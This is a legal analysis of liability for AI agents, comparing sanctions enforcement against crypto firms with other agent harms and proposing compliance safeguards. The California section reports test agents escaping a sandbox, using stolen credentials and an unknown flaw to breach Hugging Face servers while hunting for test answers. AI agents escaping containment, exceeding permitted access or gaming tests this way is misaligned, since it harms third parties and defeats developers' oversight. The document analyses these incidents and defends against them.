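The company would almost certainly be liable for the support, because the service is the same whether a person or an agent writes the answer. DLA Piper reads the Exodus settlement as applying sanctions duties to customer support practices and technical configurations, even at a company that does not process transactions directly. The company also could not shift responsibility to the agent. Lee and colleagues recount that Air Canada tried this when its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and a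 Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. That ruling does not bind American courts, but OFAC is unlikely to be more sympathetic.

The size of the penalty is less predictable. Most of Exodus's starting penalty came from the 12 answers in which staff explained the sanctions block and still recommended a way around it. With an AI agent, there may be no employee who understood the block and chose to recommend a way around it, so OFAC might treat every answer as an ordinary violation. But an agent can give the same bad answer to everyone who asks, and at $1,000 each, the starting penalty for 10,000 such answers would be $10 million.

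OFAC could still find recklessness in how the company set up the agent. For example, someone may have instructed the agent to suggest a VPN whenever a user cannot connect. A manager who approved that instruction after the Exodus settlement, without excluding users in embargoed countries, would have ignored a public warning. If the agent had instead given the advice against its instructions, and the company had corrected it promptly, OFAC would have much less reason to call the case egregious.

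The company that supplied the model is probably a minor target, because the wallet company chose the instructions and dealt with the users. But the supplier's servers may send answers directly to users in Iran, so the same question arises about what the supplier had reason to know.

### A sanctioned group runs a downloaded model

Suppose a listed group downloads a model's published weights and uses the model as an agent to run its finances. The developer receives no request, no payment and no user details, and it cannot switch the copy off.

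The developer's risk is low, though no court has ruled on the point. The exemption for information favours standardised material, and OFAC let Americans publish Tornado Cash's code while the mixer was under sanctions. *Van Loon* and the ranking by Enzer and colleagues also favour code that nobody controls, but both concern smart contracts, which carry the forbidden payment themselves. A developer who publishes weights is in a somewhat better position, because weights carry no money.

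The developer could lose this protection by dealing with the group directly. Answering its technical questions, adapting the model for it or selling it a support contract would each be a service to a blocked person. The website that distributes the weights is also more exposed than the developer if it requires an account, because it may be able to recognise and refuse a listed user.

Developers outside the United States face a different risk, because OFAC could designate them for material support without proving any violation. Publishing a file that anyone can download would be a weak basis for designation, but help aimed at the sanctioned group would be a strong one.

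The Americans most likely to break the law in this case are those who sell to the group's agent. With x402, a seller may know only a buyer's wallet address. Cloudflare presents this as an advantage because agents can try a service without opening an account. A US company that sells data to the group's agent has dealt with a blocked person, and it may also have to freeze the payment and report it. BitPay's settlement over buyers it did not screen is a close precedent. However, BitPay sometimes had the buyers' names and locations, and an x402 seller may have neither.

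### When only the agent saw the warning

If only the shop's agent saw the seller's Sevastopol address, the shop is still liable, but who knew about the address could affect whether OFAC calls the case egregious.

If a human buyer had read the page, a court could usually treat the buyer's knowledge as the company's. Courts have sometimes also combined what several employees knew, a doctrine that Gervais and Nay cite from corporate criminal law. These rules were made for people. Software is not a legal person, so it has no knowledge in this sense to pass on to the company. Gervais and Nay would ask what the people who deployed the agent knew about the risk, rather than attribute knowledge to the agent.

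OFAC has a simpler route, because its Guidelines also count what managers should have known from readily available information if they had taken reasonable care. The shop may well hold such information in a log of the pages an agent read, just as Bittrex held IP addresses that it did not check.

The comparison is imperfect because an IP address is a short entry in a database, whereas an agent's log might run to thousands of pages a day, and a single line in it is not obviously "readily available". But software can search text easily, and in 2021 OFAC suggested that crypto companies use keyword lists of Crimean places. If the log sits on the host's servers, where the shop cannot read it, OFAC would have a better argument that the host had reason to know.

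A shop that reads the log at the end of the day can stop later payments to a sanctioned seller, though not the first. If an agent pays the same seller 300 times in a month, the shop could plausibly say that it had no reason to know about the first payment, but it would have trouble saying so about the last.

Companies have good reasons to keep these logs anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests a record of what an agent did, when and why could help prove the user authorised it. Lee and colleagues advise keeping evidence of the agent's limits, tests and approvals, because this can distinguish a supervised agent from an unmanaged one. The same logs might contain a note by the agent that the seller was in Sevastopol and had the lowest price. The note would be strong evidence that the warning was available but weak evidence of wilfulness, since no person wrote or read it.

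### When ignoring the logs is wilful blindness

The doctrine of wilful blindness treats people as knowing a fact if they took care not to find it out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must both believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, which are easier to prove.

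A manager who hears that the agent has probably been paying sellers in Crimea, and orders his staff to stop recording sellers' addresses, very likely meets this test. A shopkeeper who never opens the logs because she is busy does not, though she may be careless. Enzer and colleagues give a similar example of a deployer who knows its agent works in high-risk places, or with poorly vetted sellers, and deliberately avoids screening.

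Gervais and Nay would extend the doctrine to untested agents. They argue that because companies can test how an agent behaves under pressure, failing to do so in a high-risk setting may support an inference that the company was aware of the danger. This is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech* unless the company had some reason to suspect what the test would find. The Court required deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact, and skipping a test is usually an omission. Their argument works better for recklessness, which can be enough for OFAC to call a case egregious.

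To convict the manager of a crime, prosecutors would also have to prove that he knew it was unlawful to pay such a seller. Wilful blindness can stand in only for knowledge of who the seller was. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law should be a backstop for harm by AI agents and that civil penalties will often fit better. The easiest person to prosecute would be a manager who read a log entry about a payment to a listed seller and then let the agent pay that seller again. Prosecutors would not need to rely on wilful blindness, because he would have known who the seller was.

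## Would regulators treat other misuse of AI agents the same way?

Paying a listed seller is a violation even if nobody at the company was at fault. The laws covering most other harm an AI agent could do, such as deceiving shoppers or breaking into a server, usually require authorities to show what somebody knew, intended or should have done to prevent the harm.

### A writing tool and its users' fake reviews

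Rytr sells an AI writing service with more than 40 uses, from emails to advertisements, and one of them was writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that this tool filled reviews with specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. Anyone who posted such a review would almost certainly be posting something false. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC voted 3–2 to bar it from selling any service for generating reviews.

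The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and that offering a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews was itself an unfair practice.

In December 2025 the FTC, which by then had only two of its usual five commissioners, set the order aside. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception:

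- it gives them deceptive marketing material;
- its product is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.

The commissioners found none of these in the 2024 complaint. It did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The commissioners also quoted a dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, who had warned that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers.

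The comparison with pencils is weak because Rytr's software invented the details, whereas a pencil maker does not compose the lie or keep a record of it. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC had alleged that some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews. The commissioners had a stronger argument about the evidence, since a customer could generate thousands of drafts and publish none.

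OFAC did not need to show that Exodus's users in Iran had harmed anyone, because helping them was itself the violation. "Reason to know" also appears in OFAC's Guidelines, but it mostly affects the size of the penalty, whereas the FTC treated it as a condition of liability in Rytr.

The FTC also had a political reason to reverse itself. The White House's AI Action Plan had told it to review old orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the agency had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify them. State regulators became more active in 2026, as the firm had expected.

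### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

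California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of unfair competition, which under California law includes any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and of creating a public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI:

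- deliberately removed or left out safeguards during testing that it builds into its public models;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later;
- assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

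*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing, and that Meta and Google made comparable disclosures. OpenAI could argue that other labs have had similar trouble, but this could hurt its case, because a danger that every lab has recognised is foreseeable. It would do better to argue that the labs did not yet see the danger clearly in early July. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) suggests as much, recounting that Anthropic found its own incidents only because it looked back after OpenAI's. California's answer is the alleged warning signs in the preceding weeks, and the case may depend on whether Bonta can prove them.

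Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public does not depend on whether the attack was foreseeable, so it may be easier to win. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The gap looks bad, although the two numbers may be based on different definitions of an incident.

California wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. As with OFAC's penalties, the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a court counted one for each of 80 incidents, the defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted one for each of the 700 agents, they would owe $3.5 million. If it counted one for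 every person who read a misleading promise, the total could be much larger.

OpenAI built these models, set their task and ran the agents, so it was both developer and deployer. California's suit therefore resembles the Binance case, in which one company built and ran the software. It will not resolve whether a developer is liable for what a customer does.

A Florida suit bears more directly on that question. In June 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly because a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University had allegedly used ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

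Strict liability in such a suit usually means product liability, so the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective. Even if Florida wins, OpenAI would not be liable for every crime someone plans with its chatbot.

### Can a company commit a crime through its agent?

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

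Under federal hacking law, it matters a great deal whether a person or an AI agent decided to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Under sanctions law, having an agent act in place of a person would not change civil liability.

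Several former federal officials doubt that the hacking law fits. Leonard Bailey, who led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not turn to the current statute for a charge. Kiran Raj, another former department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagrees. He argues that only the first company whose agents did this could claim ignorance, and that any further incident after several would at least be "knowing". OFAC reasoned similarly about Binance, whose managers knew that their engine would match Americans with Iranians. But the hacking law requires awareness of what made a particular access unauthorised, and a general expectation that agents sometimes escape is better evidence of recklessness than of that awareness. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, says the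 Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

People who want charges often point to Robert Morris, whose program spread out of control in 1988 and disabled parts of the early internet. A jury convicted him although he had not meant to do damage. But Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, while OpenAI tried, however badly, to keep its agents away from them.

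The government has shown little interest in bringing a prosecution. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Todd Blanche, whose memo narrowed crypto prosecutions before he became attorney general, said the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

When a customer sends an agent to someone else's website, a court may also have to decide whether the customer or the developer did any hacking. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shops for users, for reaching Amazon's site after Amazon had told it to stop. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering California and other western states, held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites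 Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

That ruling helps developers, but it came early in the case and concerned an agent doing what its user had asked. It might not help OpenAI, which had no outside user. By the court's reasoning, OpenAI itself may have accessed Hugging Face's servers, and its main defence would be that it did not intend to.

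Two senators want to weaken that defence. In October 2026 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Operators would be liable for recklessness, and developers if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

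Even this bill, which could send executives to prison, requires some fault. It also faces opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### Europe's investigations and its new product law

The European Commission could soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026. This could happen within the month or slip to January. The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the matter as the first test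 of how the rules are enforced.

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

OFAC penalises a forbidden transaction and generally leaves each company to choose its precautions. Under the AI Act, the Commission would instead penalise OpenAI or Anthropic for inadequate precautions, and would not have to treat the break-in itself as the violation.

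The EU has a different law for compensating victims, the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in 2024. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

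This liability is strict, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data used solely for work. A developer could be liable if its agent wiped a family's photographs, but probably not if the agent sent the family's savings to a swindler, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. As a company, Hugging Face could not have claimed. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would protect some publishers of model weights.

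In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume that a developer's or deployer's breach of duty caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that loses money to somebody else's agent must therefore usually rely on national law and prove fault without that help.

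### American proposals and the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops defendants in civil suits from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It creates no new claim. A plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground, and a defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it. Attorney General Rob Bonta could try to use the statute against OpenAI, but it covers harm "to the plaintiff", so he might have to persuade a court that it applies when the state is suing.

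Congress has considered bills that go further. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Plaintiffs could sue over careless design or inadequate warnings, which would require proving fault, or over a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, which would not. A deployer who substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it could be liable as a developer.

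In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. But the administration has not sided wholly with the labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department includes OFAC, told lawmakers he opposed giving the labs a "liability exemption".

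### How far does the comparison with sanctions hold?

| | Sanctions cases against crypto companies | Other harm by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What a company can check | Lists of people and addresses, and customers' locations | Often nothing so definite |
| Where the evidence is | Public ledgers and company records | Mostly private logs |
| Whose act is unlawful | The company's own payment or service | Often a customer's |
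| Who can bring a case | Mostly the federal government | Federal, state and foreign authorities, and victims |

A wallet company can compare an address with the SDN list in a fraction of a second, but a host has no list for checking whether a customer's agent is collecting a real debt or an invented one. The same email could serve either purpose. Checking the SDN list doesn't prevent every violation, since OFAC also penalises payments to unlisted addresses that belong to listed people. Some other misuse can also be checked against a list. A lab that tests hacking agents can write down exactly which computers they may touch and treat any other connection as a failure. OpenAI's agents went beyond a limit of this kind, so their case resembles a sanctions violation more than most frauds do.

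Evidence is harder to get about AI agents than about crypto payments. Investigators can trace a forbidden crypto payment years later without anyone's permission, but only the host, and perhaps the deployer, can read what an agent did and why. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had to tell it about the attack, and Bonta complains that his subpoenas have produced little beyond public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out that AI companies have no duty to report rogue models, according to 葉.

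But OFAC also relied on private records, finding most of the exchanges' forbidden customers in the companies' own data. The larger difference is in how a case begins. A victim such as Hugging Face may notice a break-in, but a pensioner who receives a convincing email can't tell that an agent wrote it or which company hosts the model.

OFAC charged BitPay and Exodus over things the companies did themselves, which were processing payments and answering emails. If a customer uses an AI agent to defraud someone, the customer commits the fraud. American law generally holds the supplier liable only if it knew, had reason to know or meant to help, as in the FTC's reasoning about Rytr and the charge on which Roman Storm was convicted.

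Agents blur this distinction because the host's computers carry out much of the task. Suppose a customer tells a hosted agent to email 10,000 pensioners about a fake tax refund. The agent finds the addresses, writes the emails and answers the replies, all on the host's servers. The host contributes far more to this fraud than a pencil maker does to a forged letter. Still, a host that unknowingly serves a fraudster usually breaks no rule, whereas a host that serves a listed person breaks one as soon as it supplies the service.

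A company that hosts a model resembles a crypto exchange, because authorities can reasonably ask why it did not refuse a request. Released weights are more like Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools, which a federal appeals court held OFAC could not block.

The comparison with the pools is weaker outside sanctions law. The court decided what counts as property under IEEPA, but a person injured by a downloaded model would not need to show that anyone owned it. The victim could argue that the developer, which had full control over whether to release the weights, was careless to do so. A Dutch court reasoned this way when it held Alexey Pertsev responsible for the design of Tornado Cash. A downloaded model also has to run somewhere, usually on rented servers, and both the person running it and the server company can still stop it.

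**Politics.** The Binance pardon and the reversal in Rytr both followed a change of administration, so an AI company would be unwise to treat the current political mood as permanent. OFAC's penalties come from one federal office, but states and victims can also take AI companies to court. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone, and victims can often sue for fraud, negligence or a defective product without any government's support. Enforcement over AI harm may therefore be less sensitive to elections than sanctions enforcement is, but also less consistent, because different courts will reach different answers.

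### Should AI developers be strictly liable?

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI labs to someone who owns a tiger and does not lock its cage. He meant that the owner is responsible because he knew what the tiger could do. American common law is harsher, and generally makes the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked.

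Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts should treat advanced AI in a similar way. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that they classify training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do blasting with explosives. A victim would then not have to prove that the developer was careless.

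Weil's reason is partly that the victim in a negligence case usually has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the harm. This is hard when nobody knows which precautions would make a powerful model safe.

There is also an economic argument, from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a test is worth $3 million to a lab but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $500 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 million. Under a negligence rule, a lab that took those precautions would owe nothing, so it would run the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $5 million for a $3 million gain, so it would cancel the test or find a safer one. Both rules encourage a lab to take care, but strict liability also gives it a reason to consider whether the activity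 is worth doing.

This reasoning fails if the lab could not pay for the damage. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the lab's own expected loss is only $5 million because it can't lose more than it is worth. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a disaster too large to compensate. This might matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the known damage was five datasets. A lab that had to pay only for those would have little reason to change how it tests its models.

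Courts may resist the legal part of Weil's proposal. They reserve this category for activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and that are not in common use, and the danger is usually physical. Chatbots are in common use, with hundreds of millions of users. The argument is more promising for narrower activities, such as testing agents' hacking skills with the safeguards off, which very few organisations do.

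Supporters of a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable precautions, object that strict liability would penalise a developer that had done everything right. They also worry that it would harm lawful users. Crypto sanctions enforcement gives some evidence for this concern, since trading platforms banned people merely for receiving unsolicited money from Tornado Cash. A host that had to pay for every customer's fraud might similarly refuse to serve debt collectors, charities that solicit donations, or others whose ordinary work resembles fraud.

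Liability could make hosts of AI agents too cautious, though this danger is probably smaller than it was for crypto companies. OFAC's starting penalty can be many times the size of a small payment, whereas damages in a lawsuit normally match the loss, so a host would have less reason to turn away a customer who posed a tiny risk. But a host earns only a small part of the benefit that its customers get from an agent, so it would still tend to be too cautious if it paid for all of the harm.

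A duty of care also has weaknesses. Judges and juries would have to decide what counts as reasonable in a field where practice changes every few months, and the evidence would be in the developer's logs. A developer could also meet its industry's standard even if the whole industry was careless. Pusateri's statement that every major lab faces the same challenge would then be a partial defence, though it would be irrelevant under strict liability.

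Rules based on intent, which Patel's remarks favour, would protect developers best. They work well against people who build tools for criminals, or who advertise to them as one of Samourai's founders did. But they would not have covered any known break-in by a lab's agents, because nobody at the labs intended one. They also discourage companies from investigating their own products, an incentive OFAC has consistently refused to create.

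OFAC combines these approaches by holding companies liable regardless of fault but considering fault when it sets the penalty. This works because officials have wide discretion over the amount and the penalty doesn't compensate a victim. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge cannot award less compensation on the grounds that the defendant was careful, since the victim's loss is the same either way. Strict liability for AI harm would therefore be tougher on careful companies than the version crypto companies have faced.

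### What the record predicts

The firmest prediction is that blaming an AI's autonomy will fail as a defence. OFAC rejected that defence in the Binance settlement, California has banned it in civil suits, and Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. Criminal law is the main exception, because prosecutors must prove what a person knew, and an agent's unexpected behaviour can be evidence that nobody knew what it would do.

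Authorities will probably also start by pursuing whoever controlled the agent. California sued the company that ran the test, and the Commission is questioning companies in the same position. For ordinary business agents, the deployer and the host usually share control, so it is less clear whom authorities would pursue. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning points towards the user who gave the instruction, while a regulator looking for an effective remedy may prefer to pursue the host.

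Crypto sanctions enforcement does not support a prediction that developers will be strictly liable for their customers' other misuse. OFAC can impose strict liability only because Congress banned dealing with sanctioned parties, whatever the customer went on to do. No comparable ban covers serving a fraudster or a hacker. Florida's suit could change this if its strict liability claim succeeds, but the Rytr reversal and the Hawley–Murphy bill both suggest that liability will depend on what the developer knew or should have known.

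Liability may then depend largely on when a host is on notice. If a bank tells a host that one of the host's customers is running the fake tax refund scheme, the host has reason to know of the fraud from that day. If it leaves the account open, it is serving the customer with reason to know of the fraud, which even the commissioners who cleared Rytr accept as a ground for liability.

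## Which safeguards would this kind of liability encourage?

A host that is liable only once it has notice of a fraud has a reason to act on warnings. A shop that is strictly liable for its agent's payments also has a reason to avoid violations that no reasonable check would have caught. It might let the agent buy only from sellers the shop already knows.

Strict liability rewards any precaution that prevents violations, because the company then has fewer to pay for. OFAC also gives credit for a good compliance programme, but this rewards a narrower set of precautions, because officials can credit only what a company can show them. A screening service leaves records, while a decision to keep an agent away from anonymous sellers may leave none, even if it prevents more violations.

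The credit still matters, because strict liability alone can discourage a company from checking itself. The law professor Jennifer Arlen made this point about employee crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that monitors its staff prevents some crimes but also creates evidence that prosecutors can use against it, so it may prefer to monitor less. Reducing the penalty for companies that monitor offsets this disincentive.

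### When the incentive fails

Suppose a company's agents would make 20 small forbidden payments a year, and a $6,000 screening service would stop 15 of them. If OFAC found every violation and charged the $1,000 starting amount for each, screening would save $15,000 in penalties, so the company would buy it. If OFAC found only one in ten, the expected saving would be $1,500, so the company would not buy it.

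High penalties can make up for poor detection. If a $40 payment does about $40 of harm, a $1,000 penalty is enough even if OFAC finds only one such payment in 25. Public ledgers also make forbidden crypto payments easier to find than most violations, but they do not help detect forbidden services, such as an AI agent's advice to a user in Iran, which may appear only in the company's own files.

Penalties also have little effect on a company that can't pay them, such as a lab whose accident costs more than the lab is worth. Participants in a June 2026 meeting suggested compulsory insurance or "staking", in which an operator deposits money that it can lose, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's notes, *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). They had higher-value transactions in mind, so the idea wouldn't cover an agent that makes 300 payments of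 $40.

### Screening in the signing layer

Bittrex's vendor checked customers' names but not their locations, and the aircraft-parts supplier SkyGeek checked its customers only once. A deployer can avoid both mistakes by having the signing layer screen the seller against the current SDN list and check any sign of its location before every payment. These checks should run in ordinary code outside the language model, because a malicious web page might trick the model into skipping a step but can't change code that the model doesn't control.

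Wallet providers already screen addresses for agents, but this fails when the sanctioned party keeps changing wallets. In their proposed rule for stablecoin issuers, FinCEN and OFAC recount an allegation that the Russian exchange Garantex moved its working funds to a new wallet every day to evade tracing. Screening can also stop working without anyone noticing. OFAC has seen violations after someone misconfigured or deactivated compliance software, or changed it during an update. A deployer can catch such failures by regularly proposing test payments to listed addresses and confirming that the signing layer refuses them.

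### Using what the agent reads

BitGo logged IP addresses for security but never used them for sanctions screening, and CoinList overlooked the word "Crimea" in its customers' addresses. For an AI agent, the comparable data is the text of the pages it reads while shopping. Ordinary software could extract postal addresses and telephone codes from those pages and pass them to the layer that signs transactions.

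An agent's software could also look for inconsistencies, such as a seller whose contact page names one company and whose invoice names another. Shaheen and colleagues include conflicting identity details and requests to pay a third party in their list of warning signs.

But the seller writes the website and can lie on it. The check will also stop some honest sellers. A filter that allows for alternative spellings, as OFAC recommends, might mistake a photographer in Sebastopol, California, for one in Sevastopol.

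### Spending limits and human approval

Circle lets owners set daily or monthly limits on what an agent spends. A limit should apply in the signing layer, not just in the agent's instructions. Participants in the roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202, and one concern was that agents may not follow their instructions.

Limiting how much an agent can spend gives weak protection against sanctions penalties, which depend more on the number of transactions than on their value, as BitPay found. A deployer could therefore limit how many payments an agent makes to a new seller, or have it pay by invoice. Combining the 300 payments of $40 into four weekly payments of $3,000 would reduce the starting penalty for an ordinary, undisclosed case from $300,000 to $40,000.

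Circle emails a one-time code when someone sets the list of addresses an agent may pay. If the agent can read that inbox, it might be able to approve changes to its own limits, so the code should go somewhere the agent can't access.

Enzer and colleagues suggest that when a payment looks suspicious, the system should pause, investigate, record its reasoning and refer some cases to a person. They warn that authorities may treat the lack of such a step as evidence of poor controls. CoinList similarly held each order while it checked for suspicious activity.

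Reviewers can easily get too many false alarms. If the software flags one payment in 200 but only one in 100,000 is forbidden, an employee would have to review 500 flagged payments to find one violation, and would probably start approving them by habit long before then. Human review is more useful for a narrower group, such as a company's first payments to new sellers.

### What the agent tells users

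Exodus's terms of use did not protect it, and K2 Integrity concludes that OFAC gives companies no credit for contract terms alone. Enzer and colleagues suggest writing the terms to cover software acting for a user and making each agent record that it accepted them. This may help a company sue a user who breaks the terms, but it does little to stop the violation.

The technical safeguards are to block IP addresses in embargoed places and to stop service when a user reveals that he is in one. IP blocking fails when the user uses a VPN or runs his agent on a foreign server. The second safeguard depends on recognizing such statements in conversation, so it needs testing.

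A tester could play users who mention Isfahan instead of Iran, write in Persian, reveal their location halfway through, or ask why an exchange has blocked them. Tests must be large to find rare mistakes. If an agent gives forbidden help in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 100 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of catching it. A 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 conversations. Software can run that many cheaply, but the company has to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model, because the new version may answer differently.

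### Logs and the power to stop

OFAC requires companies to keep the kinds of records that exposed the exchanges, and to keep them for ten years. The proposed stablecoin rule cites Gracetown, a company penalized $7.1 million in December 2025 for reporting failures as well as forbidden dealings.

For agents, the most useful log records what ordinary software did, including the address, the amount, the screening result and the version of the sanctions list it used. This is more reliable than the agent's own explanation of a purchase. *x402-compliance-receipt* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a standard receipt for sanctions checks on x402 payments. Such drafts are works in progress that last at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 27 November.

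Logs don't stop payments, and Binance let its matching engine run for years after managers knew what it was doing. A deployer should be able to withdraw an agent's permission to sign payments, which works even if the agent or a copy of it keeps running. But a person may act too slowly. An agent that makes one payment a second can make 3,600 in the hour before somebody reads an alert, and if they all break the rules, the starting penalty is at least $3.6 million. The signing layer could instead stop automatically after it refuses a payment or detects an unusual number of new sellers. Stopping wouldn't reverse payments already made, though a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze the money.

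### Who is behind the agent?

BitPay screened merchants but not their buyers, and BitGo generally did not verify the country its customers gave. Identifying the other party is even harder with agents. Clifford Chance notes that someone can create millions of wallets in seconds, and that an agent may exist only briefly.

The roundtable discussed a "Know Your Agent" scheme using signed credentials:

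1. A person or company gives its agent a digital credential and signs it cryptographically.
2. The agent presents the credential when it buys something.
3. The seller checks the signature, which ties the purchase to whoever issued the credential.

This works even for short-lived agents because the agent needs no legal identity of its own. But the credential is only as reliable as the identity check on the person behind it. Shaheen and colleagues describe North Korean workers who combined stolen identities with "laptop farms", rooms of computers in the United States that make foreign workers appear to be logging in from there. Such a worker could issue a valid credential in someone else's name.

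The technology exists, but few companies use it, and competing schemes could leave sellers unable to read each other's credentials. Some participants thought agent identity was a distraction because existing law already deals with software that acts for people. The credential mostly helps sellers, but the shop in the photograph example needs to know who it is paying, so sellers would have to present credentials too.

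### Deciding whether to report

A deployer that finds a forbidden payment in its logs has to decide whether to tell OFAC. If it considers only the starting penalties, it can use them to work out when reporting would save it money.

| Violation | If reported | If OFAC finds it | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 payments of $40, ordinary | $6,000 | $300,000 | 2% |
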